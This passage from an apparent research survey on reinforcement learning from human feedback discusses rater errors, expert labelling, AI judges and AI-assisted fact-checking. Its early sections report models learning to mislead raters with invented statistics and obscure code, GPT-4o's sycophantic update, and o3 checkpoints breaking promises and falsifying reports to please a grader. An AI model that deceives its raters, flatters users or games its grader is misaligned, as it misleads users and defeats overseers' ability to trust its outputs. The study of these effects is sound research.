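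The raters' comments and the answers themselves suggest what changed. Before RLHF, the reading model often argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which exposed its mistakes. After RLHF, it argued consistently and supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so raters relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of the raters' tests. One of them passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it usually failed the first test a rater wrote.

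Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. The increase in persuasive errors therefore seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### The dispute over how realistic the experiment was

Wen and colleagues described their training process as standard. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the process was unusual in two ways that Wen and colleagues did not mention in their paper.

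First, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model in training. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer, it classified 86–88% as insufficient. Second, the reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Because they were not given the story, they could not check an argument and could reward it for sounding right. With the general reward, the trained model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

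Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The reward model was still trained on general human preferences, so in this case ordinary labels were enough to make the model more truthful once the reward model had the full story.

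The rerun does not show that the missing text caused the whole problem, although Chandna and colleagues say in their summary that it did. When they shortened the stories again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have made some difference, but the researchers did not test which.

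Their evidence has other limits. They reran only one of the three experiments. For the programming experiment, they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not retrain that model. They also did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes would have misled raters.

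The version of the critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to simulate people who don't have time to check a long text. They never instructed the model to deceive the human raters or directly rewarded it for doing so, so they still regard that deception as unintended. They add that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

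The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Paid raters often judge answers without the source they need, like someone who compares Answer A with Answer B without finding the simvastatin trial. A model that can't find the right answer can increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive, but a developer who wants correct answers about a story would normally let the model read the story.

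The critique disputes whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect, not the measurements of the human raters, who did accept more wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence of what training can do when neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth, but it doesn't show how often commercial training meets those conditions.

### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but they attribute this to feedback from users, which they distinguish from paid annotators' judgements. Paid annotators can follow instructions, look up claims and take tests with gold labels, while users who click a thumbs-up button do none of this and usually have a stake in the answer.

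*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures, but does not test, that feedback from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. Its reasoning is that raters tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, and people who judge answers to their own prompts share any misconceptions those prompts contain.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

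According to this account, the update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI published no figures, so this example uses invented ones to show how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an endorsement of a false belief 0.20 lower than a correction, as it would if 45% of raters preferred the endorsement. A second reward, learned from users, scores the endorsement 0.41 higher, as if 60% preferred it. If the developer combines the two, the total favours the endorsement once the users' signal has more than about a third of the weight. Training would then push the model towards endorsing the false belief, even though the paid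 raters' labels were as good as before.

OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. The trial could not have independently checked the new reward, because both measured whether users were pleased.

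The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and had changed its standing instructions as a quick remedy. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. The episode also concerned tone and validation of users more than factual accuracy. Still, it shows that a developer can lose the benefit of careful labels by adding a less reliable signal.

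### Models that respond to what they think the grader wants

In all of these cases, training strengthens behaviour that earned a high reward. A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader wants and provide it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking. They tested for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

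Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that tries to please its grader acts the same as one that tries to do what its developer intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the model was responding more to the grader than to the leadership. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

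The researchers began with questions of coding style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They tested whether the model sided with the grader or with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones did in all three comparisons. This increase was clear on some evaluations, but results were mixed on others. The model's preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

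In the next test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

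The evidence comes from one training run that used automated graders and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways they did not measure. The results therefore don't show that RLHF on human preferences has the same effect.

A model that had learned what raters tend to miss could apply that knowledge to questions that never appeared in training, so wrong labels could do harm well beyond the topics on which they occur. More accurate labels would reduce the reward for using that knowledge, but they would not reveal whether the model was tracking the truth or the raters' approval. A model tracking approval might correct the belief about the three-hour gap when it predicted that raters would read the trial, and endorse it when it predicted that they would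 not.

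## What expert raters add and where experts fail

Developers can reduce the number of wrong labels that reach training by hiring raters who know the subject. A pharmacist should fall for Answer B less often than a contractor who has never heard of simvastatin. The size of the difference depends on whether the pharmacist already knows the answer, knows how to check it, and has time to do so, none of which a credential guarantees.

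A cardiologist who prescribes statins every day may know that grapefruit juice is a problem and still believe that a three-hour gap solves it. Doctors do tell patients to take some pairs of medicines several hours apart, so medical training could even make B sound more plausible. A clinical pharmacologist may not remember the trial from 2000 either, but would know that a study measuring drug levels in the blood at different times after the last glass could settle the question. That knowledge helps only if the pharmacologist looks for the study. At the pace of Hosking and colleagues' raters, who typically spent under three minutes on a pair, the pharmacologist would have to rely on memory, like the cardiologist. A layperson who had happened to read the trial would label the pair correctly.

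### The market for specialist raters

AI companies still pay for human expertise even though they have the strongest models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI hire specialists to label data, either directly or through vendors. For *GDPval*, a benchmark of realistic work tasks, OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Candidates needed at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) write that their company, Forum AI, interviews former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and finance executives about how they would judge an AI model's answers.

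Experts' time is expensive. GDPval experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task the first time. Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of that time at $86, based on median wages for each occupation, and say the market rate for such experienced people is probably higher. At $86 each, one expert label for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $2.8 million. A chatbot's answer takes less time to grade than a folder of spreadsheets and slides, but checking the simvastatin trial alone could take an hour.

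This cost is one reason to have specialists write rubrics instead of choosing between answers. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points attached, that an AI model then applies to each answer. For the grapefruit question, a pharmacologist might award 8 points for explaining that a gap of a few hours does not remove the interaction and 2 for suggesting the user ask a pharmacist, and subtract 10 for calling any amount of juice safe.

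A preference label on A and B covers only that pair, while a rubric that takes the pharmacologist an hour to write lets a model grade thousands of answers to the same question. But a mistake in the rubric can also affect thousands of grades. If a cardiologist who believed in the three-hour gap wrote the rubric, it would award points to every answer that recommended the gap.

### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

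A researcher could measure what expertise adds by having experts and lay raters judge the same answers, then comparing both sets of ratings with a gold label. The studies that come close to this design have conflicting results. In Wu and Aji's experiment, annotators with master's degrees clearly distinguished correct answers from answers with major errors, while the crowd scored the two kinds almost the same. But Aroyo and Welty's medical experts did no better than a crowd at identifying what a sentence expressed.

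*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared how trained and lay raters judged emotional support. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts from people in distress, sometimes in the role of a friend and sometimes as a therapist. Among other things, raters looked for endorsement, which meant agreeing with the user's account of what caused a situation or who was to blame. Two raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 replies. About three lay raters, from a group of 94 adults recruited online, also judged each reply.

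A majority of the lay raters caught 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly lie between 42% and 75%. The lay raters caught more of the comforting behaviour (86%). They also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend's replies endorsed the user's account more often. Developers who relied on lay ratings of helpfulness would therefore have missed this difference in endorsement.

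The trained raters were not a very reliable standard, though. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with each other was 0.80 for comforting behaviour but only 0.40 for endorsement. Endorsement is also a matter of interpretation, so no physical measurement can show which rater was right. The study suggests that training helps people notice a subtle kind of agreement with the user, but it doesn't show how much expertise would improve factual labels.

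MultiPref, the dataset Zhang and colleagues used to study disagreement, could provide a more general comparison of experts and crowdworkers because each pair has two labels from each group. Without gold labels, though, the comparison could only show where the groups choose differently, not whether the experts are right.

Combining the four votes could also waste the experts' knowledge. Suppose each expert has an 80% chance of choosing A on the grapefruit pair and each crowdworker has a 15% chance. If all four votes count equally, A wins 18% of the time, B wins 27% of the time, and the vote is tied the rest of the time. The two experts alone would both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time. So a developer who pays for experts on a topic where the crowd is usually wrong should keep the experts' votes separate from the crowd's.

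### How much of HelpSteer3's gain came from specialists

HelpSteer3-Preference is the largest public test of specialist preference labels covered here. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared over 40,000 pairs of answers. The science and technology (STEM) subset required annotators to have a relevant degree, the code subset required software engineering experience, and the multilingual subset required fluency in the language. A general pool labelled the rest. Annotators could search the web to check claims but could not use AI tools.

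Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the labels and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which measure how often a model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. The models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, compared with previous best published scores of 70.1% and 64.3%.

These figures make specialists look very valuable, but the researchers also trained the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on other datasets and on separate parts of their own dataset.

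| Training data | Pairs collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference (older data) | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| General pool | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM specialists | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code specialists | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Fluent speakers of other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four subsets | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

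The older data, which had no specialist pools, already produced scores of 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench with the new base model. That accounts for more than half of the improvement on the first benchmark and nearly half on the second. Labels from HelpSteer3's own general pool did about as well as the older data.

The model with the top RM-Bench score was trained on the multilingual subset, whose annotators qualified by speaking a language rather than by knowing a subject. Its advantage came from the fact that style affected its scores less. On RM-Bench's hardest items, which pair a plain correct answer with a longer or more heavily formatted wrong one, it scored 80.0%, against 71.1% for the model trained on the other three subsets. On the easiest items, where style favours the correct answer, it did worse (86.5% against 92.1%).

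The code specialists' labels gave mixed results on code. A reward model trained only on them scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's coding questions, while one trained only on the STEM specialists' labels scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they told the code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks measured only correctness. An annotator who prefers a readable program with a bug to a terse one that works may be following the instructions.

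The best evidence for specialists is that the STEM subset did about as well as the general one with roughly a quarter as many pairs. But the two subsets covered different questions, which could explain the result. No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of expertise. That would require having the general pool label the same STEM pairs, with the same instructions and pay, and training a second reward model on those labels.

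The reported agreement rates don't settle the question either. They were almost identical (0.894 among STEM specialists and 0.896 in the general pool), and the researchers calculated them after the same kind of filtering as in HelpSteer2.

### What disagreement between professionals means

Experts who reliably knew the right answer would usually agree with each other. In GDPval, professionals compared work by AI models with work by people in their own occupation, spending over an hour on the average comparison, and agreed 71% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors, who had no comparable expertise, agreed 72.6% of the time, though on much simpler material.

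Some of the GDPval disagreement reflects taste. Graders could consider structure, style, format and relevance as well as correctness, and GPT-5's work lost mainly because of formatting. Other experts then reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, they judged its work better than the human's. In another 29%, they judged it unfit for use, including about 3% where they judged it catastrophic, for instance because it contained a dangerous mistake. In the remaining ratings, about half of the total, they judged it acceptable but weaker. Two professionals could easily disagree about such cases without either having made an error.

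The benchmark has no gold label for these comparisons, so nobody can tell how many disagreements come from a mistake that one grader missed. If every comparison had one right verdict, 71% agreement would mean the graders' average accuracy was at most 82%.

HealthBench offers a narrower test because physicians judged one written criterion at a time instead of choosing the better answer overall. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a criterion. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked 77% of verdicts as "met", and two people answering at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. The physicians' actual agreement of about 78% was therefore only about 13 percentage points above chance.

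Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in these verdicts by source. Differences in individual physicians' leniency accounted for 2.4%, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%. The last figure includes real differences in answer quality as well as unexplained disagreement, because verdicts on good and bad answers will differ even when physicians never disagree.

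The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much variation comes from physicians disagreeing about the same answer. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variation within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree about it, or 0.11. That is around 60% of the total variation of 0.18. More than 20 points of the 81.8% therefore come from cases where physicians agreed that one answer met its criterion and another did not.

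The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement among physicians. Criteria that required a value judgement caused slightly more disagreement, but this explained little of the total. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusual physicians did not cause the problem. The researchers also found no benefit from matching physicians to cases in their specialty, but this test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

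Missing information had the clearest effect on disagreement. Other physicians had already sorted some of the prompts by kind of uncertainty. Disagreement was 28.0% when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% when only the medical evidence was uncertain, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer describes an open medical question fairly, but they have more trouble when, for example, a user asks about grapefruit juice without saying which statin they take, because each physician may assume a different statin.

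Even so, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest could be random error, but no physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent on hard cases, averaging more of their verdicts would reduce the error.

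Experts agreed even less about AI research. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to compare reports that an automated research system had written. Participants had a graduate degree and either verified expertise in computer science or a specialisation in AI. Five people judged each of ten pairs, and two people who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

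Agreement of 58% is close to chance. If all 50 participants had tossed coins, agreement would have been at least this high about 9% of the time. The experiment had no gold label, and each person judged only one pair, so the result could reflect errors, different ideas of good research, or reports of nearly equal quality. If each pair did have a right answer, 58% agreement would mean the participants' average accuracy was at most 70%. The result gives developers little reason to treat one qualified person's preference between two research reports as the truth.

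### Humanity's Last Exam as a test of expert checking

Disagreement about overall quality is weak evidence of how well experts check facts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, is a better test because each question has one recorded answer that other people can compare with the scientific literature. The questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Each contributor had to supply a detailed solution.

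The benchmark's reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, which helped the contributor improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. Few preference labels get this much expert attention, but the reviewers did not have to spend more than five minutes verifying an answer.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents to search scientific papers, later examined the chemistry and biology questions. It reported that published research contradicted 29% of the recorded answers. The benchmark's developers then ran their own checks and estimated an error rate of 18%.

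The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. FutureHouse looked for conflicts with the literature, while Phan and colleagues describe the problem as disagreement among experts. An answer that conflicts with a published paper may still be right, because the paper may be mistaken or may concern slightly different conditions. If both figures applied to the same questions, experts would have accepted the recorded answer in more than a third of the cases where the literature seemed to contradict it.

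A dispute about snakeflies shows how hard these cases can be to settle. One argument against the recorded answer about what the insects eat was that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand, so there could be no record of them feeding on species there. But the *Encyclopedia of Insects* reportedly mentions that people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand about a century ago, although they did not become established. This undermines the argument but doesn't prove that the recorded answer was right.

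Both organisations also had an interest in the result. FutureHouse promotes the idea that AI agents can search the literature well, and the authors wanted people to trust their benchmark. Still, even the lower estimate means that nearly one answer in five failed a check after several experts had approved it. A model that answered all of those questions correctly would lose marks for disagreeing with the answer key.

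Reliable checking was especially important because of how the organisers selected questions. Contributors first tried their questions on leading AI models, and a question normally went forward only if the models got it wrong. If the recorded answer was wrong, models that answered correctly would be marked wrong, and the question would go forward.

The effect could be large. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and 5% had a wrong recorded answer. If no model happened to give the same wrong answer, all 3,500 of those questions would have gone forward, making up 27% of the questions reviewers saw, compared with 5% of those submitted.

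The prizes may have added to the problem. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone whose question they accepted. This rewarded contributors for defeating the models, and an honest mistake in the answer could help them do so.

The organisers also wanted questions that a quick web search would not answer. This stopped models from looking up the answers, but it stopped reviewers too. In five minutes, a reviewer can check whether a question is clear and the solution looks reasonable, but doesn't have time to find and interpret a source like the simvastatin trial.

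Developers can create the same problem in preference data by sending experts only the pairs on which a reward model disagrees with the crowd. Those pairs will contain an unusually high share of mistakes and difficult questions, so experts need more time on each than the few minutes they spend on an ordinary pair.

### Whether AI judges can spread expertise

A developer who can't afford an expert for every pair might train an AI judge to imitate one. In three of the studies above, an AI judge agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, or more often.

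| Study | What experts judged | Agreement between experts | Agreement of AI judges with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work | 71% | 66% |
| Artiles and colleagues | AI research reports | 58% | 68% |
| Chi and colleagues | Endorsement of the user's account | 0.40 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

The last row compares two AI judges with the average of the two trained raters, on the scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Chi and colleagues warn that matching this average closely does not make the judges better than people. Averaging removes some of each person's random error, so almost any reasonable judge will match the average more closely than one person matches another.

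The same effect could explain the results for the research reports. If each expert gives the consensus verdict 70% of the time, with random departures, two experts will agree 58% of the time. A judge that always gave the consensus verdict would agree with each expert 70% of the time, close to the 68% that Artiles and colleagues found. Such a judge would have no random error, but it would repeat any mistake in the consensus.

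Forum AI bases its AI judge on explicit standards. Goldfarb and colleagues first interview senior experts about real AI answers and turn their reasoning into written rules. A second group of experts applies the rules to a set of answers, and a senior expert settles any disagreements. The company then adjusts the judge until it reproduces those verdicts, and tests it on separate answers.

They tried this on answers about the news. For each source an answer cited, the judge had to choose one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and decide whether a state controlled it. On a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.81 on source type and 0.97 on state control. It scored 0.86 on whether an answer was politically neutral.

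Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to design their own ways of rating sources from a short description of the task and some examples. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement, the agents scored 0.03 and 0.30 for agreeing with experts about which sources were bad, while the calibrated judge scored 0.79. The researchers conclude that a capable model alone cannot replace expert guidance.

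The experts' own categories determined which sources counted as bad, and the agents never saw those categories or any expert labels, so part of the gap may show only that a judge does better when it has been given the marking scheme. The calibrated judge was also much less successful at scoring the sources of a whole answer. Its correlation with the experts on that task was 0.37, still higher than the other agents' 0.14 and 0.16.

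Above all, the company has not yet published a test of the judge's factual accuracy. A judge could correctly identify a medical journal as a scholarly source but miss that the cited article contradicts the answer. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that a different panel might have set different standards.

Experts may also be unable to write down everything that guides their judgements. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. They gave the model each expert's professional background, either alone or with the expert's stated criteria. With the criteria added, the model matched seven of the nine experts less often. In the worst case, exact matches fell from 31.7% to 18.3%.

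The experts may have relied on knowledge they could not express, or they may have come up with their written criteria only after scoring the proposals, when they answered the questionnaire. The technique for adding text to the model may also have worked poorly. In any case, the experts were scoring qualities that depend heavily on personal judgement, such as innovativeness and market size. A rule that a three-hour gap does not make grapefruit juice safe is much easier to state in full. Rubrics are therefore likely to work better for specific factual claims than for an expert's overall sense of quality.

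But a clear rule can still be wrong. If every expert on a panel believed in the three-hour gap, testing the judge against more of their verdicts would not reveal the mistake. The developer would have to pay a specialist to compare some of the rules with evidence such as the simvastatin trial, which takes an hour per rule rather than per answer.

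## Giving raters evidence, critics and other help with checking

Most of the hour needed to check Answer B goes on finding and interpreting the simvastatin trial. An AI assistant could do much of that in seconds. It could show the rater evidence, such as a sentence from the trial report about drug levels 24 hours after the last glass, and leave the rater to decide what it means for B. Or it could give a verdict, such as "Answer B is wrong". A developer can also use AI without showing raters anything, by routing items so that the AI labels those on which it is probably right and people label the rest.

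Assistants make mistakes, so raters can trust them too much or too little. Over-reliance means following the assistant into a mistake that the rater would not have made alone. Under-reliance means getting an item wrong even though the assistant had it right. Good assistance has to reduce one without increasing the other, since a rater could avoid under-reliance just by copying every verdict, or over-reliance by ignoring them all.

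### A fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested evidence, verdicts and routing on the same task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked raters whether each was accurate. The gold label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking.

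They also trained an AI rater, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, to work in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for text that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. Select the most relevant passages and quote them word for word.
4. Explain whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

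The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results, leaving about 33 per sentence on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and its confidence was the share of runs that reached it, so 20 runs out of 33 gave a confidence of 61%. This measures the AI's consistency, which need not match its accuracy, but in this experiment ratings with higher confidence were more accurate.

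The human raters came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, and the researchers had not selected them for skill at fact-checking.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One unaided rater | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of unaided raters | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI rater, with unaided raters deciding its least confident cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters also seeing search results and quotations | 91.3% |

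### What routing gains and what it misses

Human verdicts improved on the AI's results even though people were less accurate overall, because people did better on the sentences where the AI was least confident. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority verdict of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences produced a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts, or 1.6% of the full set.

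Routing cannot fix errors that the AI makes confidently, because those cases never reach a person. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences and kept about 125 of these, so even perfect human raters would have raised the final accuracy only to about 93.5%. If many websites advised leaving a few hours between grapefruit juice and a statin, the AI rater might find such a page on every run and accept B's claim with high confidence.

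The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably makes routing look a little better than it is. Routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs.

### Why quotations helped more than verdicts

Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 raters each to find out what to show people on the difficult sentences. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. Only the group that saw search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was significantly more accurate than the unaided group. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences.

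| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters a lot when the AI was right and harmed them about as much when it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on four in ten of these sentences, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Verdicts would do less damage on sentences where the AI was confident, but the developer could just use the AI's rating for those. Routing leaves people with the cases where the AI's conclusions are least reliable.

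Quotations avoid this problem if the AI searches well but reasons badly. Suppose it finds the simvastatin trial, which reports that the effect of the juice fades over the next 24 hours, and concludes that a three-hour gap is enough. A rater who sees only the quotation has a good chance of noticing that 24 hours is much longer than three, but may not stop to compare the numbers after also reading a fluent explanation of why B is right.

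The results do not show that raters can resist bad evidence. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, and the quotations may have been sound in many cases where the verdict was wrong. An assistant that quoted only pages recommending a gap between doses could mislead raters without stating any verdict.

In the same experiment, search results without selected quotations made no significant difference, so the selection seems to matter. A wrong verdict significantly worsened raters' judgements when it came with a confidence score, but not when it came alone. All the assisted groups had read warnings that the AI's output could be misleading.

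Paying raters for accuracy did not fix over-reliance either. In a separate test, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among raters without assistance, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, which suggests that they tried harder. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still made mistakes by following it.

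### What changed as raters gained experience

The 91.3% result came from a later round of 264 raters, which was open to people from the earlier experiments. With quotations to read, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the difficult sentences and the majority on 84.5%. The comparison figure of 71.3% came from the first round, when the raters were newer to the task, so the improvement reflects both the evidence and practice.

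Results from a later wave suggest that practice mattered a lot. Unaided individuals now reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set, up from 75.1%, and routing the difficult sentences to unaided raters gave 90.3%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence cut their odds of rating a difficult sentence correctly by about 27%.

Experienced raters can probably find good sources themselves, so the assistant has less to add, but its wrong verdicts can still mislead them. They may also have taken more care, since raters in the later wave completed about 13 ratings an hour, averaged over all conditions, compared with 25 in the first. Raters who are given enough time and practice may therefore need less assistance, and a developer who tests an assistant on new raters should test it again a few months later.

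All of these accuracies measure agreement with the three trained fact-checkers, who can also be wrong. The researchers reviewed some of the gold labels and found them very accurate. But the difference between 89.3% and 91.3% is only about 38 sentences, and gold labels are least certain on difficult sentences.

### Routing on a wider range of tasks

Routing gained much less in a follow-up study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering specialist knowledge, web research, long texts and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They compared GPT-5-mini with 420 people recruited through Prolific. They excluded one dataset from the routing test because the AI already answered 98.3% of its questions correctly.

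On the 952 remaining test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best form of routing reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone, which could easily be chance. Unlike Jain and colleagues, these researchers set their cut-offs on separate data. Their unassisted participants could also use AI tools, though not exclusively, so some of the "human" answers may have contained AI errors.

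The gain could have been larger. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect router would have reached about 78% accuracy. But the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. On the deception transcripts, the AI was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

The subject of a question might be a better guide. In one set of transcripts, people noticed attempts to manipulate the user socially, such as coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. But a developer would need gold labels for each kind of question to establish these patterns, and the patterns could change with the next model.

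Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on questions where the AI had low confidence. Raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the AI's own answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance, and raters still adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time. The suggestions they adopted were right 22% of the time, presumably because one of the two was sometimes correct.

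Another method split each question into smaller ones and asked people only about the parts the AI was unsure about. This seemed to help with long reading passages, although the test included only 16. It failed completely on the deception transcripts. For example, the AI responded to a conversation about gardening with questions about gardening, and never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Such help can direct raters away from what needs checking.

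### Critics that look for mistakes

A critic is a model that points out possible faults in an answer. Unlike a simple verdict, each criticism concerns a particular passage, which the rater can then examine. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an influential early critic that OpenAI trained from GPT-4 to review computer code.

Training a critic with human feedback has the usual problem that raters may not know whether a criticism is valid. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. When the contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, they knew of at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

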